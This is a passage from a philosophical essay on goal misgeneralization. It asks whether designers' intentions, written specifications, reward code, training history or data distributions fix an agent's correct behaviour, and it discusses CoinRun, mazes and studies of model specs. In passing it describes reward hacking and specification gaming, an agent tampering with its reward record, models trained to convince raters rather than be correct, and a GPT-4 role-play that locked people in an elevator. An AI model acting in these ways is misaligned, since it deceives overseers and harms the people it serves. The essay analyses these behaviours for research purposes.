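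It is harder to show that the team's intention fixes an answer outside training, for two reasons. First, the team may never have wanted anything that bears on the choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Second, even if the team did want lines, Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes this an intention about lines, rather than an intention that the agent go to lines when there is a yellow one and to yellow objects otherwise. Everything the team thought and did during training fits both. Learning more about the team can show whether the first problem arises, but it cannot answer the sceptic.

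A defender of this standard can try to identify the designers' intention with what they had in mind, what they would say if asked, or what they wrote down.

### What the designers had in mind

Langosco and colleagues built their test mazes to separate colour from shape, so they had thought about the choice, and they still stated their verdict with an "if". A company might instead train the same agent for a product and never think about gems. Its designers may have pictured the agent reaching a yellow line, but they could have pictured this whether they cared about lines or about yellow things. They may have said to themselves, "It should reach the yellow line," but taken literally, that sentence doesn't cover a maze without one.

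Still, an intention can cover cases that nobody thought of. A woman who resolves to thank everyone at her party has resolved to thank the guest she never noticed. Similarly, designers who want the CoinRun agent to get the coin want it to get a coin in the middle of the level, even if they have only pictured one at the end. The maze is a harder case because the designers' general aim could concern lines, yellow things or yellow lines, and they never had to choose among these during training.

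Sometimes the designers have a further aim that determines what the agent should do. If the company wants a robot that follows markings on a warehouse floor, which happen to be yellow, the agent should go to the line, but if it wants a robot that removes hazardous objects, which the warehouse paints yellow, the agent should go to the gem. Rapaport filled the gaps in his wife's instructions in this way. But a team that only wanted to see whether its training algorithm worked may have no further aim that distinguishes lines from gems.

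Appealing to what the designers had in mind therefore settles many ordinary cases. It does not answer the sceptic, who can still ask what makes the designers' further aim about floor markings.

### What they would say if asked

We could also show the designers a picture of the test maze and ask them which object the agent should reach. If their intention is whatever they would answer, it covers almost any case we can describe to them. Software developers do something similar when they use surveys, prototypes and focus groups to find out what clients want.

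But what a designer would say depends on her dispositions, and these include dispositions to make mistakes. If she is tired, she might approve of a run because she mistakes the gem for a line. Counting only the answers she would give when alert and well informed helps only if we can explain why those conditions are the right ones. Stabler's appeal to normal conditions faced the same difficulty.

Another problem is that the designers may be making up their minds for the first time when they answer a question about gems. The woman in Kripke's example, by contrast, takes herself to be following what she already meant by "plus" when she answers 125. The designers could say "The line, obviously" whether they are reporting an earlier intention or forming a new one. If they are forming a new one, their answer sets a standard for the next version of the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent was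 already wrong when it went to the gem. Their answer might even depend on the wording. They could say yes when asked whether the agent should go to the shape it trained on, and also when asked whether it should go to the colour it trained on.

What designers would say is better treated as evidence of their intention than as the intention itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that checking a specification against clients' intentions would require access to their mental states.

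### What they wrote down

A written statement avoids some of these problems. The designers can write it before training, and anyone can consult it later without guessing what they had in mind. Developers of language models write such statements, called model specifications or constitutions, to set out how a model should behave. Developers also use them in training, for example by having another model judge responses against the written rules and making its judgments part of the reward.

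These texts are as open to the regress of interpretations as any other rule, but a deviant reading that nobody would adopt does not threaten a specification in practice. Disagreement among sensible readers about what the text requires would be a more serious problem, and two papers from 2025 offer evidence that it would occur.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that specifications leave open. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict, along with versions slanted towards each value, producing over 410,000 scenarios. The researchers gave these to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured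 each value. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever value had the larger one. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement.

They then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification of April 2025. Three models, including one of the five being tested, graded the responses. Each grader read the whole specification and judged whether each response complied, and the majority decided. All five tested models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed least and 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most.

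Zhang and colleagues infer that the specification is often at fault in such cases, because at least one of five models that respond very differently should have found an acceptable response if there was one. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since all five could fail a clear rule for other reasons. The examples strengthen it. In one scenario, a user asks for information that could be risky but could also serve legitimate research. Giving it conflicts with the specification's safety restrictions, and refusing conflicts with its instruction to assume the best intentions.

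The graders' disagreements are more directly relevant to the intention view, because the graders had the same text and the same responses. Across 5,000 responses, one grader found fault with 48.1% and the other two with about 36% each. Any two graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One grader passed the response because it contained no falsehoods. Another failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both graders were applying a requirement of accuracy, but they disagreed about whether an omission can violate it. Either reading is defensible, and the people who wrote the specification may not have considered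 the question.

Another example is less troubling than Zhang and colleagues suggest. A user in a dangerous area asks how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refuse to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggest safer alternatives. The graders passed all five responses, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification lacks detail. But the people who wrote the specification may have been willing to accept either kind of response. The target function for a language model could assign each request a set of acceptable responses, and a rule can permit several responses and still make clear which ones they are.

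The graders were language models, not the people who wrote the specification. The percentages also do not show how often ordinary requests expose a gap, because the researchers designed their scenarios to create conflicts. A second group used ordinary conversations instead.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare rules for AI with laws, which courts also must apply to cases their drafters didn't foresee. They describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The model had been told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, it decided to lock them in the elevator.

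For their main experiments, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five openly available language models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in more than 85%. One of these two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to say whether, for example, a corrected paragraph of English does that. A single dissenting judge is enough to break unanimity, but these results still show how much can depend on who applies a rule.

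He and colleagues tried two remedies, both with counterparts in law. One was to tell the judges how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from legal practice, including a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad reading based on the rule's purpose. On the five most divisive rules, judges given the same strategy usually disagreed less than judges given no instructions, though the benefit varied from rule to rule.

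The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. For this, the researchers prompted one model with each of the twelve strategies in turn, so that it stood in for twelve interpreters, and measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −sum over verdicts y of P(y) × log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, so D is 0 when they all agree. Small changes of wording greatly reduced disagreement. For example, "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average score of 0.413 over 5,000 held-out conversations, while "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" scored 0.033. Seven human annotators checked the revisions, and most of them saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones the researchers selected.

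But interpreters can agree and still be wrong. A panel that unanimously read "plus" as quus would also score 0 for disagreement. One wording of a rule that He and colleagues studied requires a response to discourage and oppose torture and cruelty, while another forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe satisfies the second wording and arguably breaks the first, so the choice of wording could change the verdict on a very large number of ordinary responses. Low disagreement doesn't show which wording the rulemaker wanted, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

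To acknowledge this is to treat the text as an attempt to express an intention, just as Turner's developers do when they revise a specification that misstates what the client wanted. One could instead treat the text itself as the standard, whatever the designers had in mind, as a strict textualist treats a statute. Correctness would then depend on what the words mean in the public language. This position is respectable, but it gives up the designers' intention as the standard, and the sceptic can still ask what fixes public meaning.

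### Designers who disagree

Designers may want different things, though the discussion so far has assumed that they agree. An AI company may have hundreds of people working on a model, as well as managers, investors and customers with views of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how software developers gather the intentions of various stakeholders into a structured set, but those intentions can conflict. If one designer of the maze agent wants it to go to lines and another wants it to go to yellow things, their intentions together do not determine one function.

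A majority vote would settle this in some cases, but majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose a maze contains a line, a gem and a star. One designer prefers them in that order, a second prefers the gem, then the star, then the line, and a third prefers the star, then the line, then the gem. Two of the three prefer the line to the gem, two prefer the gem to the star, and two prefer the star to the line, so whichever object the agent reaches, a majority would have preferred another. The team could let its leader decide or adopt a rule for breaking ties, but the standard would then depend on that procedure as well as on what the designers want.

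Agreement on a text can hide differences in what the designers intend. He et al. note that vague drafting helps legislators reach agreement, because each can support the statute with a preferred reading in mind. The same could happen with a model specification. Two designers might both sign a rule that the model should be accurate while disagreeing about whether leaving evolution out of the homeschool curriculum is inaccurate.

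People who contribute to an AI system's principles can disagree widely. In a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. The participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, according to He and colleagues. One proposal was that AI should be accepting of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organizers filtered out many conflicts, though some remained. This filtering was sensible, but it also helped determine the collective intention.

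### Intentions here and elsewhere

The best reply to the sceptic is that designers' intentions are no more doubtful than anyone else's. The doubt about whether a team meant lines applies equally to a diner's intention to order soup and a parliament's intention to repeal a law. If the sceptic is right, nobody has ever intended one thing rather than another. Almost everyone believes instead that something gives intentions their content, and if so, it does that for people who build networks too. A judge can find that a builder broke a contract without first explaining how words and thoughts get their meaning, and researchers can say in the same way that an agent failed to do what its designers wanted. Even in his argument about machines, Kripke allows designers' intentions to settle what counts as a breakdown.

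The reply is persuasive, but anyone who gives it must accept that the view does not explain where correctness comes from. The content of f* comes from the content of people's thoughts, and the sceptic's question was about the content of those thoughts.

The reply also leaves some cases undecided, because intentions rarely cover every case. A man who asks his flatmate to buy milk may have no intention about oat milk. If she comes home with some, he can say that he would rather have had cow's milk, but not that he had asked for it. The company that never thought about gems may be in the same position. If none of its further aims favours either lines or yellow things, its agent neither misgeneralized nor generalized correctly by going to the gem.

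## The training loss or reward as the standard

The designers at the company that never thought about gems may have had no view about which object the agent should reach in a maze without a yellow line, but they did write a reward function. This program turns events in a maze into a number, and anyone can run it again on a new maze. The loss or reward is an attractive standard because it is explicit, doesn't depend on what anyone remembers wanting, and gives a score for every case on which it can run. Shah and colleagues build it into their definition, where the scoring function gives the intended goal. But people use "the reward" for three different things, and only one of them has all these advantages.

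### Recorded rewards, reward code and intended reward

Many algorithms train an agent on a list of its moves, where each entry contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The reward values in this list are the recorded rewards, and the program that computed them is the reward code. The intended reward is the function the programmers were trying to write, such as one that rewards getting coins.

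In CoinRun, every recorded reward of 10 comes from a level with the coin at the right-hand end. The list has no entry for a coin in the middle of a level, so it doesn't determine the reward for such a coin. It fits both a function that rewards getting the coin and one that rewards reaching the end, just as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus.

The learning algorithm uses only this list. Suppose a second team had written code that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the spot beside the end wall, whether or not a coin is there. With the same levels and random seed, both teams' computers would have recorded the same numbers and produced networks with identical parameters.

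The two programs score the agent differently once someone moves the coin. The code that Langosco and colleagues used returns 10 when the agent touches the coin and 0 when it runs past, so the agent did badly by that code but well by the second team's. Each program therefore largely meets the extensionality condition. Kripke's sceptic can still ask how to interpret the program, but the code has a settled meaning if the basic terms of the programming language do.

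In practice, a reward or loss also can't score a case until its inputs exist. Suppose the maze code gives a reward when the agent reaches whichever object is stored as the goal. Anyone who builds a test maze with a red line and a yellow gem must decide which of them to store as the goal before the code can return a score. Similarly, a loss for labelled pictures compares the network's output with a label, so it can't score a new picture until somebody labels it. For a language model that learns to predict the next word, the loss depends on how a passage actually continues, so it can't score the model's answer to a question that nobody has answered yet.

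The code also scores outcomes, whereas f* assigns an action to each situation. The usual way to get from one to the other is to say that the right action in a state s is the one that leads to the highest expected total, with later rewards counting for less:

f*(s) = the action that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow if the agent takes the action and then continues as well as possible, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The discount is usually part of the learning algorithm, not the reward code, but it can change whether a behavior counts as an error. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent picks up keys, uses each one to open a chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent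 routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Collecting the extra keys earns no reward and delays opening the chests. If γ is 1, the delay does not reduce the total reward as long as the agent finishes in time, so the detour is not an error. If γ is 0.99, the detour is an error, because a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 after a delay of 20 steps and 0.55 after a delay of 60.

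CoinRun avoids these problems because the game still contains a coin, and an agent that misses it scores 0 whatever the discount factor. In other cases, the intended reward could fill some of the gaps, but that reward is whatever the programmers had in mind, so using it as the standard means going back to the designers' intention.

### Rewards that are wrong

A more serious problem with using the reward code as the standard is that the code could never be mistaken. Suppose a CoinRun programmer types −10 instead of 10 for the coin reward, and training produces an agent that avoids coins. She would say she had made a mistake and correct it. But to call −10 a mistake, she has to compare the code with something else. If the code itself determines which outputs are right, then avoiding coins is right and she has nothing to correct.

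Real errors are usually subtler than this. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write that reward functions are rarely perfect, because they often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. The designer of a game like Keys and Chests, expecting keys to be scarce, might reward the agent for each key as well as each chest. In a maze full of keys, the agent would then earn a high reward by gathering keys it will never use. Researchers would call this specification gaming. But if the reward function as coded is the standard, it has no flaw to exploit and the agent is behaving correctly.

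The distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization therefore needs a standard by which the reward itself can be judged. The subtitle of Shah and colleagues' paper, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals", presupposes such a standard, since a specification can be correct only if it could have been incorrect.

A defender might accept this and use two standards, judging the reward by what people want and the network by the reward. The scheme that separates ideal, design and revealed objectives does this, and it is consistent. But a claim of goal misgeneralization then no longer implies that anything has gone wrong. Suppose the coin in the mistyped game was always to the agent's left during training, and the agent learned to run right, away from it. In a new level with the coin on the right, the agent runs straight into it. The agent has misgeneralized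 by this standard, because it is competent, its reward is low and its behaviour fits a goal other than the one in the code, even though it did what the programmer intended.

### Correct on the training cases

Shah and colleagues require correct feedback only during training, so one could reply that the code doesn't have to be right everywhere, as long as every recorded reward was right. In CoinRun, the agent had got the coin each time it received a reward of 10. In specification gaming, on this account, at least some of the recorded rewards are wrong.

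This is a sensible way to draw the boundary, and people can often apply it, because judging whether one run deserved its reward is easier than writing a function for all possible runs. But it relies on a standard beyond the reward to judge the training cases, and it doesn't settle what is correct in other cases. The second team's code also gave correct feedback on every training level, since an agent that reached the end had always got the coin too. If correct feedback in training were enough to make a program the standard for new levels, both programs would qualify, even though they reward different behavior when the coin is moved.

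The two teams also show a problem with the boundary between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming. Suppose both wanted an agent that gets coins. Their networks are identical, and both run past a moved coin. Shah and colleagues propose judging by the feedback, which means both networks misgeneralized. Under Langosco and colleagues' proposal to judge by the score, the first team's network misgeneralized because its test reward is low, while the second team has a case of specification gaming because its network's test reward is high. This difference depends entirely on the reward the programs would give in levels that neither team used in training. It matters to anyone repairing the code, but it can't have affected what the networks learned.

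Developers commonly adjust the language models behind chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of responses, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and they then train the language model to score well on those predictions. The reward model can score any response, however unlike the ones the raters compared, but it may itself generalize badly. If its scores were the standard, any response it scored highly would be right. To say that the reward model has gone wrong, developers have to compare its scores with the raters' preferences or with the instructions they gave the raters.

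### Reward as a cause

Some researchers think that it is a mistake to treat reward as a description of good behaviour at all. The best-known argument comes from Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. (He is not the Turner who wrote about specifications.) He starts from what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind he discusses, the update after an action is roughly:

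change in parameters = step size × reward that followed × direction that makes the action more probable

The reward appears in this rule only as a multiplier, and the rule does not require the network to represent the reward or to want it. Alex Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

Alex Turner's main example is an AI system whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash being put away, such as those for recognizing trash and grabbing it. The system may later discover that the button causes these changes. But training has strengthened plans for dealing with trash, not for pressing buttons, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without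 reward, and he doubts that deep reinforcement learning will usually produce one. Some people object that training selects agents for high reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

The argument has been controversial. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum post, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023, Alex Turner added a note restricting the essay to algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. The essay still covers CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues used PPO. Turner also now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning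 begins.

This dispute is about what trained systems will pursue, but a system can be judged by a standard it doesn't pursue. A pupil can get a sum wrong without caring about marks. Similarly, reward could be the standard of correctness for an agent even if no agent ever aims at it.

Alex Turner's further claim, that reward does not express how good an outcome is, is more damaging. Reward shaping supports it. Designers who want an agent to reach a coin may add a small reward for each step towards it, only to speed up learning. An agent that delayed reaching the coin to collect more of these rewards would be treating a training aid as the goal. But the same reward can both train an agent and measure its success, as a teacher's marks can both shape a pupil's habits and record which answers were right. Whether a particular reward function also measures success depends on whether somebody has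 adopted it as a specification.

### What training selected for

If reward matters mainly as a cause, perhaps a network's causal history can supply a standard, with no need for designers. Biologists talk about functions in much this way. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect of its earlier instances that helps explain why the trait exists now. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject the theory but call it the most widely accepted account that defines functions by their history. Hearts pump blood and make a noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect.

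Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used this theory to answer Kripke. Her example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts a passing female by turning according to a rule:

turn = angle of her image on his retina − 1/10 of the image's angular velocity ± 180°

If a female's image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, a male hoverfly turns 130°. Suppose no male ever saw a female whose image moved in a particular direction at between 500° and 510° per second. The ancestors' successes would then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that it tells the male to do nothing in that range. Millikan denies that the male has the purpose of following the quoverfly rule. His ancestors reproduced because they followed the original rule, and the exception contributed nothing. She compares this to a coat that keeps its wearer warm because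 it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red.

The theory allows for error because a function depends on history, not on present dispositions. A blind male has no disposition to follow the rule, but following it is still one of his biological purposes. Even if every normal male had a blind spot between 500° and 510° per second, the quoverfly rule would not become the right one, since no ancestor reproduced by doing nothing. *Selection is Inescapable* defines dysfunction more generally as a trait's inability to perform the activity for which selection favoured it.

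Animals can also acquire purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill after a meal later avoids food with the same taste. Millikan says that if a rat eats soap and then falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and something else caused the illness. The new purpose comes from the rat's experience and a learning mechanism that evolved because it helped rats avoid poison.

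The philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of the theory doesn't require evolutionary ancestors, which networks lack. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea recognizes three processes that can make an outcome count as success: natural selection, contribution to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Training a network is an example of the third. Under any of the three, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the disposition that produces it.

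It is less clear that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, is a kind of selection. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, ties functions to differences in persistence or reproduction within a population whose members affect one another's chances. A single network in training does not compete with other networks. Someone could treat the circuits inside it as the population, since strengthening one may weaken another, but they would have to show that the circuits compete in the relevant way. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that on prominent theories, including Shea's, learning can confer functions without selection. That seems enough here, because a disposition that training strengthened is there because of what it did, whether or not the process counts as selection.

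### Coins, walls and scores

During CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent disposed to run right reached both together. Alex Turner makes the general point that if the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that runs past a moved coin may therefore be doing what training selected it to do.

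The natural reply is that the coin caused the reward and the wall did not. If a training level had no coin, the agent would have earned nothing for reaching the end, and if the coin were somewhere else, the agent would have earned 10 for touching it there. Williams, following Shea, treats frogs in the same way. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the disposition lasted because those things tended to be flies, or food. On this account, a frog that catches something that is neither has failed.

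This answer is convincing for the coin and the wall, since one of two perfectly correlated things can still be the cause. It also works for the surplus keys. Collecting keys led to reward only because keys open chests, so an agent that gathers keys when it has no chests left to open is not achieving the result that led training to strengthen the habit.

But the reply depends on what would have happened in levels that nobody ran, which the reward code determines. For the second team, the spot beside the wall caused the reward, so its identical network would have a different function. This isn't absurd, since any historical theory allows identical objects to have different functions, but it means the function inherits any mistakes in the code. An agent whose programmer typed −10 by mistake has the function of avoiding coins. The selected-effects standard is therefore no better than the reward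 code at identifying a misspecified reward.

Another difficulty is that a chain of causes strengthened the disposition. Touching the coin made the program return 10, the computer stored the 10, and the stored number changed the parameters. If the function is whatever strengthened the disposition, then getting a 10 into the record is at least as good a candidate for the function as getting the coin. On that reading, an agent that altered the record without touching a coin would be performing its function.

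At the other end of the chain, the agent ran right as a means of reaching the coin. Millikan accepts that an animal can have purposes at several points along a chain. The male hoverfly has the purposes of turning by the rule and of catching a female, and when he follows the rule in pursuit of a distant bird, he achieves only the first. By analogy, a CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin succeeds at moving right and fails at getting the coin. The theory doesn't determine which of these two purposes f* should represent. Most people would choose the coin, but probably because they know what the game is about.

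The maze is an even harder case for the theory. If the code gives reward for reaching the object stored as the goal, then neither the object's colour nor its shape caused the reward, and each only helped the agent find the object. There may be no fact about whether training selected the agent for reaching lines or for reaching yellow things. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that theories which explain meaning by biological function can accept such indeterminacy as real, and compares it to vagueness. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, training history might settle that the agent's function was to get coins but leave open the choice between a red line and a yellow gem.

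Finally, the sceptic can propose that training selected the agent for getting "quoins", where an agent gets the quoin by touching the coin if the coin is at the end of the level and by running to the end if it is not. Millikan would answer that the extra clause explains nothing, like the red of the coat. But she admits that this answer assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones such as grue, and she does not try to defend that assumption. Her reply to Kripke therefore shares a premise with the view of Lewis's followers that Burgess found incredible.

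### Truth or approval

The same problem arises for language models, the focus of most recent philosophical work. Most of these models begin by learning to predict the next word in a text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams concludes that the task is prediction, because training on next-word prediction rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true.

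He thinks RLHF changes this. Raters mark answers down for being false or unhelpful, so falsehood itself helps shape the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that when raters apply a norm of truthfulness, the model acquires the function of making factually correct statements, and a false statement is then an error by the model's own standard. On their view, the model can have this function without being accurate, just as a prey animal's reaction can be a mistake about a predator even though such animals often react to predators that aren't there.

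*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that current models have trouble meeting the theory's requirement of a suitable selection history, and that fine-tuning directs their representations towards human beliefs, expressed in texts and ratings, rather than towards the world. The counterfactual test that favoured the coin over the wall supports this view. The model is rewarded for a false answer that convinces the rater but not for a true answer she thinks is false, so truth affects the reward only through what raters believe. On this reading, when feedback makes AI systems better at convincing evaluators but no better at being correct, the systems are doing what training selected them for.

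Raters' beliefs may usually have been true, and that may be why developers pay for their ratings, but a defender who says this is explaining the training by the developers' reasons. In a more recent post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models for controlling robots, whose training connects perception and action with success. If the reward depends on whether a robot has picked up a cup, it doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. It still depends on a sensor, though, and a robot that triggers the sensor without lifting the cup raises the same question.

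### Whether selection gives a purpose

Even if these problems were solved and every network had one definite selected effect, Kripke's followers would still doubt that a network ought to produce that effect. Kripke argued that a machine's physical workings don't supply a purpose, and Burgess adds that natural selection doesn't either. An artificial heart has the purpose of pumping blood because its inventor gave it one. A natural heart also pumps blood, and animals with good circulation survive better, but in Burgess's view a Darwinian cannot say that pumping is what the heart is for.

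Most defenders of selected effects make a weaker claim than the one Burgess rejects. Garson calls functions teleological only in the sense that they often serve as causal explanations. To say that zebras' stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, for example, is to offer an explanation of why zebras have stripes. Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow the philosopher Karen Neander's phrase "descriptive normativity" for the sense in which a representation can be incorrect. Understood this way, the theory survives Burgess's criticism and gives a standard by which the CoinRun agent can fail. But it does not meet the normativity condition, because an explanation of why a disposition exists is not a reason to act on it.

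People choose a network's reward, and their intentions could supply the missing purpose. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model has, in Millikan's terms, the proper function its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries. This may well be right, but it relies on the designers again, which the appeal to selected effects was supposed to avoid.

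Without reference to the designers, the theory cannot explain why a company's retraining counts as a repair when an attacker's training does not. If an attacker changes the reward code so that training produces an agent that steals passwords, then under the theory, stealing passwords is the agent's function. If the company then retrains the agent to do something useful, the new training history gives it a new function in the same way.

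## The data distribution as the standard

Developers rarely care about training cases for their own sake. They collect a sample of emails so that a spam filter will work on next week's emails, and both sets belong to a wider population. Perhaps that population supplies the standard, and the right output for an input is the one that does best on average across it. Unlike a standard based on training history, this one stays the same if an attacker retrains the filter to let spam through, because retraining doesn't change how spam is labeled in the population.

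### The best function for a population

Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies learning from examples, has this idea built in. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the theory assumes a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and outputs, and treats each training case as an independent draw from it. P can have any shape and stays the same over time, but the learner doesn't know it. The risk of a function f is its expected loss over P:

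R(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))]

Here X is a random input and Y is the output that comes with it. The target function is the one with the lowest risk. For squared loss, (Y − f(X))², it is the conditional mean:

f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

This is because, for a fixed input x, the expected squared loss of an answer a is the variance of Y at x plus (a − E[Y | X = x])². The variance does not depend on a, and the second term is 0 only if a is the conditional mean.

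The best answer depends on the loss. For absolute error, |Y − f(X)|, it is the conditional median, as *A Bayesian Perspective of Statistical Machine Learning for Big Data* (2018) notes. If two-thirds of readers rate an essay 2 and the rest rate it 8, the best prediction is 4 under squared loss but 2 under absolute error. When there are two labels and each wrong prediction has a loss of 1, the best answer is the more probable label, and the function that always gives it is called the Bayes classifier. A population therefore determines a target function only once someone has chosen a loss.

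Once they have chosen it, the standard covers unseen emails, provided they belong to the population. The filter can be wrong by this standard, since P doesn't depend on what the filter does. But the standard determines f* only where P puts probability. Changing a function's outputs on a set of inputs with total probability zero doesn't change its risk, so both versions are equally good. This doesn't matter for the theory, because a learner whose cases all come from P will almost certainly never encounter an input where the two differ. Claims of goal misgeneralization, however, are often about inputs in such a zero-probability set.

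### Colour and shape in a table

The objects in the maze experiment have two colours and two shapes, which makes four kinds of object:

| | Line | Gem |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | in every training maze | in the test mazes |
| Red | in the test mazes | in neither |

Suppose a target function gives each kind of object a 1 if the agent should go to it and a 0 if not. Training settles only that yellow lines get a 1. Red lines, yellow gems and red gems could each get either value, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions, all with the same risk over the training population. A million more mazes with yellow lines would not rule out any of them. Two of the eight favour the red line over the yellow gem, two favour the yellow gem, and four favour neither.

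The original CoinRun experiment has the same gap. Every training level had its coin at the end, so the agent that ran past a moved coin made no mistake by the standard of the training population. This result is awkward because CoinRun is the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, and the agent's behavior is clearly wrong by the standard of the reward code.

### Random coins in 2% of levels

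Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents on populations in which some levels had the coin in a random place. When 2% of the levels were like this, the agents missed relocated coins much less often, and larger shares helped further. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% "prevents" the failure, which is stronger than the original claim of a great improvement.)

The extra levels change the standard as well as the agents. A policy that gets every coin at the end of a level but misses every relocated one now earns an average of

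0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8

while a policy that gets every coin earns 10. (The real figure would be a little above 9.8, since an agent that ignores the coin sometimes touches it by accident.) By the standard of the new population, running past the coin is a mistake, though a cheap one.

What f* requires in a level with a relocated coin is equally definite whether such levels make up 2% or 50% of the distribution. Their share affects only how much a policy loses by getting them wrong. The size of that loss matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy, and a procedure that may stop anywhere within 0.3 of the optimum could stop at a policy that scores 9.8.

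An agent can also keep a bad habit when its training distribution includes cases where the habit fails. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

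### Training against the worst case

Rare levels count for little in an average, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case instead. They use regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level θ and the return that a policy π gets there:

G(π; θ) = best achievable return in θ − return of π in θ

An algorithm called the adversary chooses whichever distribution of levels, Λ, gives the policy the highest expected regret. Training then looks for the policy whose highest expected regret is lowest:

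minimize over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

This is the minimax expected regret objective. If 2% of levels have relocated coins, a policy that misses all of those coins has an average regret of 0.2. But the adversary is free to choose only those levels, and the policy's regret on them is 10.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best possible return on the true goal in deployment, whatever mixture of levels deployment contains. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy gets the best possible return, and therefore has zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of that optimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels.

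They tested the idea in three small gridworlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner; in the second, the cheese is usually on a dish; the third is a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture misgeneralized until distinguishing levels, where the true goal and the proxy require different behaviour, made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best combination succeeded in every task at every positive share they tried, down to 0.001%, but it needed a program that solved each level to calculate the regret exactly. With regret estimated from the agent's own past scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. With no distinguishing levels in the original mixture, the method could still succeed, but only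 if its edits to existing levels could create some.

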